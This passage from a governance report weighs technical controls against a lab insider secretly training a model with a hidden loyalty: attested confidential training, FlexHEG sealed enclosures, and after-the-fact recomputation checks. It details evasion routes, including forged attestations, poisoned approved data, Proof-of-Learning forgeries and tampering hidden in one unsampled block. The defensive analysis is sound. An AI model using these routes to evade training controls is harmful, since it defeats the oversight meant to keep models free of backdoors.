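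EnclaveX uses a policy that lists the acceptable measurements. The key service runs in its own trusted execution environment, so whoever wrote the policy can check the service before giving it the policy. When a virtual machine starts, it sends reports from the processor and the GPUs to the service. If the reports match the policy, the service issues a signing key to a small module inside the virtual machine. The module hashes the training program and signs the hash. The service releases the keys to the weights and data only if that hash also matches the policy.

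The second check guards against administrators. Many companies manage their clusters with Kubernetes, and a Kubernetes administrator can open a command line inside a running confidential virtual machine with full control over it. TDX would block the engineer if she attacked from the host server, but it wouldn't stop her from getting in through her administrator account. EnclaveX gives the keys only to the approved program and disables the tools for copying its memory. For a training control, approving only images that nobody can log in to would be safer still.

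Encrypting the approved data as well would achieve little, because the engineer would use her own data. The scheme also fails if an unprotected copy of the weights exists, and a lab that trained its model before adopting the scheme probably has several. The lab can delete them, but it can't prove to an outsider that it found them all. A cleaner approach is to start with the next model, train it in confidential mode from the first step, and encrypt the weights before they leave protected memory.

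The approved program also has to encrypt everything it produces, including the intermediate copies that labs save in case a run crashes. Otherwise the first approved fine-tuning run would leave the engineer with an unencrypted copy that she could train as she liked. The machines that serve the model to customers also need the key, so they have to pass attestation too. The scheme would have to cover any experiment on the flagship's weights, but it could exempt experiments on smaller models.

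NVIDIA is building its products for customers who want protection from their cloud providers. The Chinese news site Sina (新浪网, 2026) reported that in October 2026 NVIDIA launched Confidential Bare Metal, which lets frontier labs run sensitive work on dedicated servers belonging to cloud companies. According to NVIDIA, the labs "operate and verify the environment themselves", and the infrastructure provider stays outside the trusted boundary. This protects a lab's weights, but the lab controls both the machine and its verification. An outside verifier could use the same chips, but somebody would have to persuade the lab to hand over the list of approved measurements and the key.

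### What confidential mode costs

In June 2026, two companies that sell confidential computing measured its effect on training performance. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026), from Confidential.ai, reports a performance loss of 10 to 13% on a server with eight B200s, which belong to NVIDIA's Blackwell generation. *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (Verma and Drean, 2026), from Tinfoil, reports losses of 18 to 32% on eight H200s, from the older Hopper generation, and on eight Blackwell B300s.

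Part of the gap comes from the different units. Asad and Grunseid mostly report the extra time per training step, while Verma and Drean report the loss of speed. A job that runs 32% slower takes 48% longer. The table converts both sets of results.

| GPUs | Job | Speed lost | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight B200s | 43-billion-parameter model made of specialised sub-networks | 10% | 11% |
| Eight B200s | 41-billion-parameter model, 16-bit numbers | 12% | 13% |
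| Eight B200s | The same model, 8-bit numbers | 19% | 24% |
| Eight H200s | Gemma 4 31B, fine-tuning all weights | 18% | 22% |
| Eight B300s | Llama 3.3 70B, fine-tuning all weights | 21% | 27% |
| Eight B300s | Llama 3.3 70B, fine-tuning with LoRA | 30% | 42% |
| Eight H200s | Gemma 4 31B, fine-tuning with LoRA | 32% | 48% |

LoRA trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. Verma and Drean explain that each step involves less arithmetic than training all the weights but nearly as much coordination, and that confidential mode slows only the coordination. Their figures come from one run in each mode, usually with 80 to 100 measured steps, so small differences between rows may be noise.

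Both teams found almost no slowdown in arithmetic inside the GPU. Asad and Grunseid attribute the whole training slowdown to encrypting traffic between GPUs. Encryption may not explain all of it, because Tinfoil measured a similar delay per exchange on Hopper, which doesn't encrypt those links. Verma and Drean suspect a fixed set-up delay in NVIDIA's firmware, whose code isn't public.

Even if the engineer's job took 48% longer, it would go from eleven minutes on sixteen chips to about sixteen minutes and cost a few dollars more. A $1 billion training run that took 13% longer would cost another $130 million, and nobody has shown that the slowdown would stay at 13% on thousands of machines.

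Exchanging data between machines is particularly difficult in confidential mode. Normally a network card can read a GPU's memory directly. Asad and Grunseid report that confidential mode blocks this, so data must go from the GPU through both machines' processors to the second GPU. In their tests, the encrypted path between processor and GPU carried about 10 gigabytes per second, but they didn't measure training across machines. A newer standard for connecting devices securely should remove the detour, but hardware and driver support for it wasn't yet available on their system.

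### From one GPU to many racks

Confidential computing can span several GPUs, though some descriptions from 2026 still claim it can't. Tinfoil's tests used eight at a time on both Hopper and Blackwell, and NVIDIA supports up to eight on its B200 and B300 servers, with encrypted links between the GPUs. Verma and Drean found that nearly all the earlier public measurements used a single Hopper GPU, which may be why the claim has survived.

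A job like the engineer's can already run on one server. She needed sixteen H100s, which usually means two servers, but Tinfoil fine-tuned every weight of a 70-billion-parameter model on one server with eight B300s.

The technology has moved quickly. *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) describes AICert, a prototype released in July 2024 by the Future of Life Institute, a charity, and the start-up Mithril Security. AICert used a Trusted Platform Module, a security chip found on most server motherboards, to record the software stack and tie a model's weights to the code and data used to train it. It worked only for fine-tuning on Microsoft's cloud with public data, and nobody had audited it. The chip recorded what the machine loaded but did not isolate the training program from the machine's operator. Confidential GPUs now provide that isolation.

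By model size, the largest attested training job so far appears to have been done on Silo, a private fine-tuning service from the start-up Workshop Labs. Customers use it to fine-tune openly available models on sensitive data. Tinfoil (2026) supplies the enclaves and publishes their approved measurements in a public log, so a customer's software can check a machine without relying on Tinfoil's word. Verma and Drean report working with Workshop Labs on post-training Kimi K2-Thinking, a model with about a trillion parameters from the Chinese lab Moonshot, on several Hopper GPUs. The model's original training used far more compute and happened elsewhere, without attestation. Silo protects customers from the people who run the service, but it doesn't restrict what customers teach their models, as a training control would have to.

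NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72 extends confidential computing to a whole rack, joining 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs into one protected system. VentureBeat calls it the first platform to offer rack-scale protection across CPUs, GPUs and the links between them. It was in production by June 2026, according to *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories*, which lists CoreWeave, Microsoft Azure and SpaceXAI among the cloud providers adopting NVIDIA's confidential computing. All three supply machines to leading labs.

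A 100,000-chip cluster would need about 1,400 of these racks, and attestation at that scale is still immature. Nertney and Gilson (2026), two NVIDIA engineers, presented the company's approach to confidential computing across several machines at a conference in June. They listed unsolved problems for the industry, including inconsistent implementations, gaps in the standards for attestation policies, and the difficulty of proving that separate components belong to the same system. If a verifier can't tell which components belong together, a machine that would fail attestation can forward the verifier's challenge to one elsewhere that would pass, then return that machine's report as its own.

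Chantasantitam and colleagues sketch how PAL\*M might work across many machines. Each machine would hash the records it read, and the verifier would multiply the partial results to get the hash of the full dataset. They don't address how to handle a corrupted machine, which could read the right records and still send false updates to the others. Nobody seems to have published an attested training run that spans several racks. For now, a lab could realistically attest fine-tuning on a single server, but attesting the pretraining of a frontier model remains a research problem.

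### A faithful run on bad data

A model can acquire a secret loyalty even when nobody skips the approvals and attestation correctly reports what ran. Suppose somebody slips 200 examples that favour the chief executive into a dataset of 10,000, and both approvers sign its hash without reading those examples. The approved program trains on exactly that data, all the hashes match, and the quote is valid.

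Aguirre and Millet claim that a verifier using AICert could confirm that fine-tuning "did not introduce any backdoors", but later concede that the project hadn't addressed poisoned models or datasets. They are right to concede this, and the same limit applies to PAL\*M, despite its much better hardware. A verifier can learn that the data had a certain hash, but someone still has to read the data and judge whether it is acceptable.

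Intel and NVIDIA publish reference values for their own components, but nobody publishes them for a lab's training program. Reviewers would have to read the source code, build the virtual machine image themselves, and confirm that its hash matched the one the lab wanted approved. PAL\*M's image includes the Ubuntu operating system and large machine learning libraries, which reviewers would have to inspect or take on trust. They would also need to look for inputs that the program doesn't measure, such as extra examples downloaded partway through training.

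Labs change their training code often, and each change produces a new hash. If reviewers fall a week behind, the lab will press them to approve changes before reading them. *AIBoMGen* avoids this by accepting only workflows that its operator approved in advance. A frontier lab could do something similar for its final post-training runs by freezing most of the image and letting researchers change only the data and settings, though the researchers would probably resent it.

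PAL\*M could help with part of the reviewing. It can attest a statistic about a dataset, or a model's score on a test, without revealing the data or the weights. Somebody could extend it to search the training data for mentions of the chief executive and sign the count. That would catch a clumsy insertion, but a more careful attacker could write examples that never mention the name, and reviewers would have to find those by reading the data.

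A lab can also repeat an approved run with different random settings and deploy the version it likes best. If the settings are within the approved range, every version comes with a valid quote. Chantasantitam and colleagues raise the same problem for models' answers, since a dishonest company could show only the favourable ones, and suggest that the verifier issue random challenges that expire. For training, the key service offers a simpler safeguard because every run needs the key to the starting weights. The service can count the runs, and the verifier can ask what happened to the models that the lab didn't deploy.

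## Sealed hardware for machines the lab controls: the FlexHEG design

Chip makers designed remote attestation for a customer who rents a machine and doesn't fully trust the company that runs it. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) describes keeping that company's administrators out as a primary aim of the technology. Data centres rely on locked cages and cameras to deter anyone who might open the server.

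This usually works because a cloud company has little reason to attack its own servers. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn et al., 2025) argues that the damage to the company's reputation and future revenue would far outweigh any benefit.

When a lab trains on its own machines, the controls have to restrain the same company that operates the hardware. The lab owns the building, employs the guards and keeps the camera footage, so locks won't stop its chief executive from having a server opened.

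Current attestation doesn't cover machines the lab controls. Researchers with physical access have forged attestations on current systems. In its October 2025 security notice, *TEE.fail*, Intel kept its earlier position that physical attacks of this kind are out of scope. Rezabek and colleagues report that AMD takes the same position. That may be reasonable for a product aimed at cloud customers, but it gives an outsider little reason to trust a report from a machine in the lab's own building.

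A forged report could undo most of the protections of attested fine-tuning. The outsider who holds the key to the encrypted weights might release the key to a machine that was actually running the engineer's own program. A defence ministry checking the record a year later might find an entry for an approved run that never happened.

Even an accurate report describes only one virtual machine, and Gloria Z points out that the server could run a second one without any of the monitoring. An operator with 10,000 chips who hid 1% of their capacity this way would accumulate roughly 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days and could finish the engineer's job in 42 seconds.

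### A guarantee processor beside the AI chip

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, would put a device that oversees an AI chip in the same box as the chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) sets out the design and was written for ARIA, a British government research agency. The design is mainly meant for rival states that might agree to limit AI development but wouldn't want to show each other their code. A lab and an outside overseer have a milder version of the same problem.

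The overseer is a guarantee processor, a small computer between the AI chip and the rest of the data centre. Data and instructions pass through it in both directions, so a lab could not hide work from it by using a second virtual machine. It encrypts data leaving the sealed enclosure and signs statements about what the chip has done. The design would be public, so anyone could check it for back doors.

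When many chips work on one job, each guarantee processor attaches a signed receipt to the results it passes on. The receipt can include hashes of the data and a count of the computation so far. The next processor adds its own entry, so the receipt for the finished weights goes back to the start of training.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) uses the example of counting FLOP. A single running total would count some work twice. If one chip does 2,000 operations, sends the result to a second chip that does 1,000 more, and then receives the new result back, simple addition gives 5,000 operations instead of 3,000. The receipt therefore keeps a separate entry for each chip. At 28 bytes per entry, a log for a million chips takes about 30 megabytes.

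The data hashes could expose the engineer's tiny job, which a FLOP count would miss. They would provide the outside evidence for a chain of approved training steps, even on machines the lab owns.

To verify the receipts, Petrie and Aarne suggest that the lab's software declare each operation and that the guarantee processor repeat a random sample. They would like this processor to have about 1/192 of the computing power of an NVIDIA Blackwell chip, enough to double-check one of that chip's 192 main units. They also estimate that encrypting all traffic between GPUs would take about 3% of an H100's computing power. They think developers would tolerate a cost increase of roughly 1 to 2% ordinarily and 5% to satisfy a regulation. NVIDIA's confidential mode already slows training by more than that.

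### The sealed enclosure

The guarantee processor, the AI chip and its memory sit inside a sealed enclosure. A conductive mesh could run through the walls, so that breaking through them would change the mesh's electrical properties. A battery keeps the tamper sensors working when the power is off.

If the sensors detect an intrusion, the system erases every secret in the box, including the key that signs the chip's reports, so the machine can no longer produce a valid report. The system could also destroy the AI chip, for example by blowing many microscopic fuses. Petrie and colleagues keep this mechanism separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

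How strongly the enclosure must respond to tampering depends on the control's purpose. Petrie and Aarne think an enclosure that shows signs of tampering is enough to prove what a lab did in the past. If the control has to guarantee what the lab will do in the future, the enclosure must disable the chip, because otherwise the lab could openly break the seal and keep using the chip without following the rules.

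Such a box is difficult to build for AI chips because they run hot and the hardware often breaks down. An NVIDIA B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so the enclosure has to let air or liquid through without leaving an opening for tools. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, it had 466 interruptions in 54 days, and confirmed hardware problems caused 78% of the unexpected ones. Technicians have to repair these machines, and a lab could disguise tampering as a repair. One answer is to put spare chips in each sealed unit so that it can keep running after a few failures.

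The enclosure could surround a single chip, a server, a rack or a whole data centre. Larger enclosures are quicker to design because they don't have to fit a particular chip. But each one contains more parts that may need repair, and a break-in exposes more chips.

Petrie and Aarne doubt that the best current enclosures would stop a national intelligence service. A lab's leadership has fewer resources and has to worry about employees talking, so Petrie and Aarne expect it to rely on a few trusted people. But the Volkswagen emissions fraud, which they also cite, involved dozens of employees, so a conspiracy may grow larger than they expect. Still, an obedient AI workforce would be less useful here than in Forethought's scenario, because for now a person has to open the enclosure by hand.

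### Rules that the owner can't remove

Petrie and colleagues describe how a guarantee processor could enforce rules instead of only keeping records. It could limit the compute used for one model, require safety tests during training, or block certain training runs unless a named authority has signed them.

The signature rule would fit the running example well, because the guarantee processor would block training of the lab's flagship model unless both approvers had signed the program and the data. Another rule would encrypt the weights whenever they left the box, so that only other approved boxes could use them. As with attested fine-tuning, encryption works only if no unprotected copy of the weights exists.

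Somebody has to be able to change these rules, if only to fix mistakes. Ordinary devices accept new firmware, the basic software that controls the hardware, if the manufacturer has signed it. A FlexHEG device could require signatures from several parties instead. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a small change might need a simple majority, while a complete replacement might need a larger majority. Updates that change who approves later updates need particularly strict conditions.

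A lab that disliked a new rule might never install it. To prevent this, the chip could require a licence that expires, and each licence could specify the oldest firmware version allowed. An expiring licence also works better than a remote "stop" command, which the owner could block before it reached the chip. But with a three-month licence, a lab could ignore a new rule for up to three months. Licence expiry is far too slow to stop an eleven-minute job, so the check for signatures has to happen before each run.

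Whoever controls the rules also gains an easy way to control the machines. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge the potential for abuse and offer a more modest option, the binding commitment. A chip's owner chooses rules and locks them in for a fixed period, during which outsiders can verify that they are in place.

This suits a lab whose chief executive is willing to accept limits in a calm year. The lab could commit for twelve months and promise to renew three months before the term ends, so that a missed renewal would warn its customers. But a faulty rule might block an urgent safety fix for months. The lab could let outside parties approve repairs during the term, but this would give those parties some power over the machines.

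The guarantee processor also can't determine a user's intentions. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a search for security flaws, where the hardware can't distinguish a user who plans to repair the flaws from one who plans to exploit them. They think the hardware might one day verify that a lab trained a model to follow a particular written constitution, but how to do this is still an open problem.

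### An early version on ordinary CPUs

Petrie and Aarne describe a version of FlexHEG that needs no new hardware. Its software runs inside a trusted execution environment on the ordinary CPUs that manage AI chips. The software records what the chips do, and auditors compare the records with the lab's code and data. PAL\*M's attested fine-tuning is similar.

The early version likewise can't stop the lab from running different software. Its only physical protection is what the CPU maker provides, so it also has the problem of the opened server. Petrie and Aarne think it may be good enough for domestic regulation, where a lab would struggle to hide a major effort to defeat it.

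Chip makers could add some enforcement by changing the firmware on existing chips to require regular licence renewals. Auditors would approve a renewal only after receiving satisfactory records. This would punish a lab for an unexplained gap in those records, though perhaps weeks after the engineer's job had finished.

A somewhat stronger version would use the network card that connects a server to the rest of the data centre. Other companies can replace this card without redesigning the AI chip, and Amazon is already fitting its own cards to racks of NVIDIA chips. The card is well placed to monitor a large training run, which sends a lot of data between servers. But a small fine-tuning run can fit on one server and send very little data, so the card would have to read the AI chip's memory directly. Petrie and Aarne warn that a sophisticated attacker may be able to falsify those readings.

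### Known data centres, endorsed machines and seals

Other defences don't change the chips, but try to establish that a machine is somewhere safe. The *Proof of Cloud* design combines the CPU's attestation report with a report from a separate security module whose certificate comes from the cloud company. The verifier checks that the two reports match, which means they must come from the same machine. Rezabek and colleagues built a version on Google's cloud.

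This would help with a lab that rents its machines. The outsider holding the key to the weights could insist that the job run in, say, an Amazon data centre, and the lab couldn't substitute a server it had tampered with. But the design assumes that the data centre's owner is a disinterested third party, and at Meta or SpaceX the lab's own parent company would be vouching for the machine.

*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) proposes a simpler method. Each CPU has a unique identifier, and the organisation that manages the machine signs a certificate for it. The verifier compares the identifier in the attestation report with the one in the certificate, which takes about five milliseconds. A report forged on another machine would contain the wrong identifier. If the organisation sells a machine or suspects tampering, it can withdraw the certificate without waiting for the chip maker.

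*TEE Anchor* excludes attackers who can reach the organisation's own machines from its threat model, so a lab can't usefully certify itself, but an audit firm could adapt the idea. Its inspectors would visit the lab, examine and seal each server, and sign the certificates. If they later found a broken seal, they would withdraw that server's certificate, and the key holder would stop releasing weights to it. The firm would also need a similar list of GPUs, since the certificates cover only CPUs.

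The Proof of Cloud Alliance already does something similar. Several independent organisations jointly run an append-only registry that links CPUs to physical locations. Members can witness a machine's location in person or attach tamper-evident radio tags, and a majority must approve each entry. Sakurai considers this costly compared with a certificate from one organisation. The extra cost may be worthwhile for a training control because the lab would have to win over several outsiders instead of one.

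*Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (Rezabek, Passerat-Palmbach and colleagues, 2025) reports that Apple combines outside certification of its hardware with sensors that detect physical access. Apple chose this for its own servers, which suggests that a company may accept outside checks if they help it win customers' trust.

Seals and cameras are the quickest physical protection to install. Nuclear inspectors have long used both, and most data centres already have cameras. Attackers could apparently defeat some Cold War seals, but Petrie and Aarne argue that defeating the seals on a large share of a data centre's machines would be hard to hide.

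The engineer needs only two servers. A cluster of 100,000 chips has about 12,500 servers with eight chips each, and an inspector who examines a random 1% of them has about a 2% chance of finding either of the two. The inspector would have to examine about 29% to have a 50% chance. Cameras can cover every server all the time, but they help only if the footage goes straight to someone outside the lab. Even then, the lab's technicians will have innocent reasons to open servers every day.

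Petrie and colleagues expect early FlexHEG devices to still need occasional inspections. So a lab could begin with seals, cameras and a list of machines kept by an outside party, and keep using these measures when better hardware arrives.

### How long new hardware would take

The published estimates cover different amounts of work, so the totals aren't directly comparable.

| Work | Estimate | Source |
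|---|---|---|
| Adapt existing seals and cameras into a tamper-evident enclosure | 1–3 years | Petrie and Aarne |
| Deploy FlexHEG by retrofit or firmware update, if integration is easy | 2–4 years | Petrie and Aarne |
| Build FlexHEG into all leading chips and wait for older chips to drop out of frontier development | 3.7–7.9 years | Petrie and Aarne |
| Develop on-chip controls, then deploy them widely enough | 5.5–8 years | Aarne, Fist and Withers (2024), cited by Ansari |

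The 3.7 to 7.9 years, counted from when a manufacturer begins serious work, consist of 1 to 4 years to change the designs and 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new chips to replace the old ones. If work began in January 2027, the replacement would be complete between autumn 2030 and late 2034. The two longest estimates also share an author, Onni Aarne, so their rough agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. AI could speed up the programming and some of the chip design, but companies would still have to manufacture the chips and replace millions of old ones.

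In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne hoped FlexHEG would be deployed at large scale by 2027, in time for the biggest wave of data centre construction. They mentioned one prototype, which measures power use at high resolution. It is useful for checking a lab's claims about its jobs but is only one piece of the design. A year later, Ansari still listed FlexHEG among mechanisms that are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. However, the start-up TamperSec is working on enclosures and, according to a post by jonathan h on the forum LessWrong, was recruiting engineers.

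Old chips are a bigger problem for training controls than these estimates suggest. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes that existing chips would keep running for years with limited guarantees or none. Petrie and Aarne estimate only how long it takes until old chips are no longer useful for frontier development, but sixteen H100s would still finish the engineer's job in eleven minutes. A rule that covers only new chips therefore protects a model only if its weights never reach old ones.

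### Who controls the root of trust

Even if a chip is perfectly sealed, whoever can sign its firmware can change how it behaves. On current AI chips, this is usually the manufacturer. NVIDIA could therefore sign firmware that skips the check for two signatures, and the chip would accept it. An accurate attestation report would show the new version, but NVIDIA also publishes the list of versions that verifiers should accept, so it could add the new one.

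Gloria Z points out that anyone who can certify a chip's key, as the manufacturer can, could in principle produce valid reports about any software without having the chip. Keeping the manufacturer's certification keys safe is therefore as important as the design of the hardware.

NVIDIA has little reason to misuse these powers as a favour to one lab, but a government might be able to put more pressure on it. Gloria Z thinks relying only on chip makers based in one country would probably be unacceptable for international treaties. The same concern applies to a domestic training control if the lab's leadership and its government might work together.

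The problem is most severe at Google, because it designs the TPUs on which it trains its own models. Its chief executive can presumably give orders to the people who sign the chip's firmware as well as those who run the lab and its machines. Another lab that rented TPUs would have less of this problem, because its chief executive has no authority over Google's engineers.

Petrie and Aarne suggest several ways to depend less on one company. The guarantee processor could have a public design, which outsiders would compare with scans of randomly chosen chips. A device could also contain three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and act only when two agree. Firmware updates could require approval from parties other than the chip maker, with the chip checking their signatures.

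For Google, the most practical of these might be a guarantee processor that another company designs and makes, perhaps on a network card. Google's engineers could then change the TPU's firmware but not the guarantee processor's. Google would still have to agree to install the processors, and inspectors would have to make sure it hadn't built other servers without them.

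## Checking a run afterwards by recomputation and proof

A verifier can check a lab's training run without trusting the lab's machines. During training, the lab regularly saves the weights and the data used since the last save, and sends the verifier hashes of these files. Afterwards the verifier chooses some stretches of the run and repeats the training from the weights saved at the start of each. The result should match the weights the lab saved at the end. The lab can't change a file undetected once it has sent the hash, and it doesn't know in advance which stretches the verifier will choose.

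Repeating the whole run would take as much compute as the original. It also wouldn't show whether the original run was honest. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) explains that two honest runs that start from different random weights end in different, equally valid models. A short stretch of training that starts from saved weights and uses the same data in the same order is much easier to reproduce.

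Suppose the engineer has trained her altered model on a server that keeps no records. To pass it off as the product of an approved run, she needs a false training history that leads from the approved starting weights to her model using only approved data.

### Proof-of-Learning and its forgeries

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposes a scheme to help the owner of a stolen model prove who trained it, and to catch hired machines that return false results. The trainer saves the weights at regular intervals and logs the settings and examples used. The verifier then reruns the training between some of these saves. GPUs rarely produce exactly the same result twice, so the verifier accepts any result within a set distance of the saved weights. To reduce computation, it can check only the intervals with the largest weight changes in each pass through the data, where the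 team expected most forgeries to show.

They argued that producing a false history would take at least as much computation as real training, but this turned out to be wrong. Even if it were true, it would be a weak defence against a lab, which can easily run a small job twice.

Within months, *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (Zhang et al., 2021) described an attack in which a forger takes the finished weights and invents a series of small steps leading to them, each well inside the verifier's tolerance. The forger then adjusts the data so that training on it would barely move the weights. When the verifier recomputes a step, the result is close enough to the forged one to pass.

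*Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022), co-written by several of the scheme's inventors, found that a verifier could defeat the attack by checking shorter intervals with a tighter tolerance. It then presented new forgeries that worked across different settings and took a fraction of the computation. If the verifier checks only the largest changes, a forger can also steer it towards genuine steps. The paper concluded that making the scheme provably secure would require a much better understanding of how training behaves. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed proving it secure as an unsolved problem.

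Proof-of-Learning therefore failed in its original form, but later schemes kept the recomputation and changed other parts of the protocol. Fang and colleagues had suggested commitments as a promising fix. In SciCheck, the trainer commits to a hash of the saved weights after each pass through the data, and the verifier picks which stretches of training to recompute using a random number that doesn't exist until the trainer has committed. Nguyen and colleagues also tried to detect false runs from statistics alone, such as the size of each change to the weights. None of these tests detected a fabricated run that copied genuine statistics; only recomputation did. Their models had at most 500,000 parameters, about 1/140,000 of the 70 billion in the lab's model.

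*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) adapts the idea for governments that want to enforce limits on large training runs. AI chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights held in their memory, and the lab would keep a transcript of each run. Inspectors could then ask the lab to show how it produced the weights in a snapshot. Governments would also track chips through the supply chain so that nobody could secretly stockpile them.

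This is a better starting point than Proof-of-Learning, because the inspectors begin with what the chips held instead of what the lab chose to report. But nobody appears to have implemented the whole scheme, and Shavit excludes small training runs and older chips from it. Shavit later worked with Dami Choi and David Duvenaud on a check that needs less computation, which uses the fact that a model temporarily overfits to the examples it has just trained on. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, found that this method can't reliably detect undeclared extra data, which is what the engineer would add.

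### Rounding errors and the cost of exact repetition

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000 after each addition and ends with 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008 and rounds that up to 1,010. A GPU splits long sums between thousands of threads and may combine the partial results in a different order each time. Two runs of the same training step can therefore produce slightly different weights, and the differences can grow over later steps.

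A verifier can tolerate small differences or require the lab to eliminate them. In *Towards TEE-Certified DP*, Ge, Qu and colleagues (2026) treat tolerance as a weakness, because a trainer could make many small changes that each look like rounding error. Their system, designed for training that protects the privacy of people in the data, keeps a running total of the discrepancies found on checked steps. It slowed the training of language models by 4.4 to 14.9%. It catches frequent cheating but may miss a trainer who cheats in fewer than 50 steps. In their tests, such rare cheating gained little for a trainer who wanted a more accurate model, but they didn't test how few steps it would take to install a loyalty.

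To repeat a run exactly, the lab has to fix the order of additions in every sum. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, measured how much this slows training for a seven-billion-parameter Llama model on eight H100s. Training was 1.6% slower with text sequences of 2,048 tokens and 8.2% slower with 8,192. The slowdown could be larger when a lab splits each layer across several GPUs, because the settings that made communication between GPUs repeatable cut its bandwidth by 64 to 89%. The researchers think custom software could avoid this loss.

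Repeating a training run exactly also requires matching hardware and software. A defence ministry that wanted to check a model a year later might need the same type of chip and the old versions of the lab's software.

Chips sometimes produce wrong results without reporting an error. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a training run the size of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B would contain roughly 100 to 1,000 of these silent errors. One mismatch between the original run and the recomputation therefore doesn't prove that anyone cheated, and a lab that altered a step could blame a faulty chip.

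### AFTUNE: blocks of layers and steps

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents AFTUNE, a working system for checking fine-tuning. It is designed for customers who pay a cloud company to fine-tune a model whose weights they aren't allowed to see. For a training control, the lab would take the cloud company's place and an outside verifier would take the customer's.

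A large model is a stack of layers. In each training step, a batch of examples passes up through the layers, an error signal passes back down, and the program adjusts the weights of each layer. AFTUNE divides this work into a grid of blocks. One block might cover four neighbouring layers for eight steps. A check works like this:

1. During training, the lab hashes whatever crosses the edges of each block. This includes the signals entering and leaving its layers at every step, and the weights at the start and end of its eight steps. The lab sends the hashes to the verifier and stores the data.
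2. After the run, the verifier secretly chooses some blocks.
3. A trusted execution environment on an ordinary CPU loads one of these blocks and confirms that the stored data match the hashes.
4. It repeats the block's calculations and compares the results with the stored ones, allowing for rounding.
5. It tells the verifier whether the block passed, without revealing the weights.

Neighbouring blocks share the weights at their boundary, so the lab can't swap in a different set between blocks. The chain begins with a published hash of the starting model and with data that the verifier has hashed independently. In the running example, this data could be the dataset the two approvers signed.

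The lab trains on ordinary GPUs and needs protected hardware only for the checks, whereas attested fine-tuning runs the whole job in a protected environment. The test machine had just 16 gigabytes of protected memory. An audit firm might therefore bring its own sealed server instead of sealing thousands of the lab's, but the lab would worry that the firm could copy its weights.

The ranges in the table come from three block sizes for each model. Larger blocks reduce the extra training time and storage, but take longer to check.

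| Model | Extra training time | Data stored per 2,048 examples | Time to check one block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B (language) | 11–28% | 179–304 GB | 30–122 seconds |
| Llama-3.1-8B (language) | 18–36% | 131–201 GB | 21–76 seconds |
| DINOv2-Giant (images) | 25–83% | 10–35 GB | 9–74 seconds |
| ViT-Large (images) | 26–71% | 2–7 GB | 9–22 seconds |

These tests used a simple method of updating the weights. With AdamW, which language model developers use more often, the extra time for Llama rose from 21% to 33% at the middle block size, and storage rose from 146 to 207 gigabytes. At that rate, a run on 10,000 examples would require about a terabyte of storage.

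A verifier could check every block of a run this small. Training Llama-3.1-8B on 10,000 examples produces 632 blocks if each block covers four layers and eight steps, with 16 examples per step. One trusted execution environment would need about 15 hours to check them all, and several could share the work. The engineer could then make only changes that fall within the rounding tolerance without being detected. The lab's 70-billion-parameter model would take longer, and Jin and colleagues tested no model larger than 14 billion parameters.

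### How many checks a small change would need

Longer runs have too many blocks to check them all. If the lab has altered a fraction f of the blocks, one random check misses the alteration with probability 1 − f, and k checks all miss it with probability (1 − f)ᵏ. The chance of finding at least one altered block is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

If the lab has altered 1% of the blocks, 300 checks have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of finding at least one altered block. If it has altered one block in 100,000, the chance falls to about 0.3% (1 − 0.99999³⁰⁰).

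| Share of blocks altered | Chance that 300 checks find one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 95% | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 26% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.3% | 300,000 |

Under the formula, the verifier can pick the same block twice. If a run has 100,000 blocks and the verifier never repeats one, it must check 95,000 of them for a 95% chance of finding a single altered block. AFTUNE took 48 seconds per block for Llama-3.1-8B at the middle block size. At that rate, one machine would need four hours for 300 checks and 53 days for 95,000.

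The engineer may be able to limit her change to very few blocks. She could train her model elsewhere and enter the difference as though one approved step had produced it, instead of hiding hundreds of training steps in the approved run. Jin and colleagues find that tampering confined to one step is among the hardest to detect. In their Llama example, a change to 10% of the weights could fit in one block, so checking half of all the blocks gave only a 50% chance of catching it.

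Jin and colleagues argue that the threat of detection deters cheating because a single failed check destroys trust for good. That threat may deter a cloud company with many customers, but a chief executive who wants one altered model might well accept a 0.3% chance of exposure.

The verifier can improve its odds by targeting particular blocks. If the lab made the whole change in one step, the weights would probably jump, so the verifier could check the largest changes as well as a random sample. If the lab secretly swapped the training data, the evidence is in the blocks that receive the data. In the Llama example, if a tenth of the data is replaced, checking 20% of all blocks at random has a 36% chance of catching it. Making half as many checks, all on the blocks that receive the data, raises the chance to 98%.

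A verifier could check the final fine-tuning runs completely and sample the rest of a model's history. Sampling evenly from the whole history would be a mistake, because nearly all the checks would fall on the first large run, while a small change to the model's goals is more likely in post-training.

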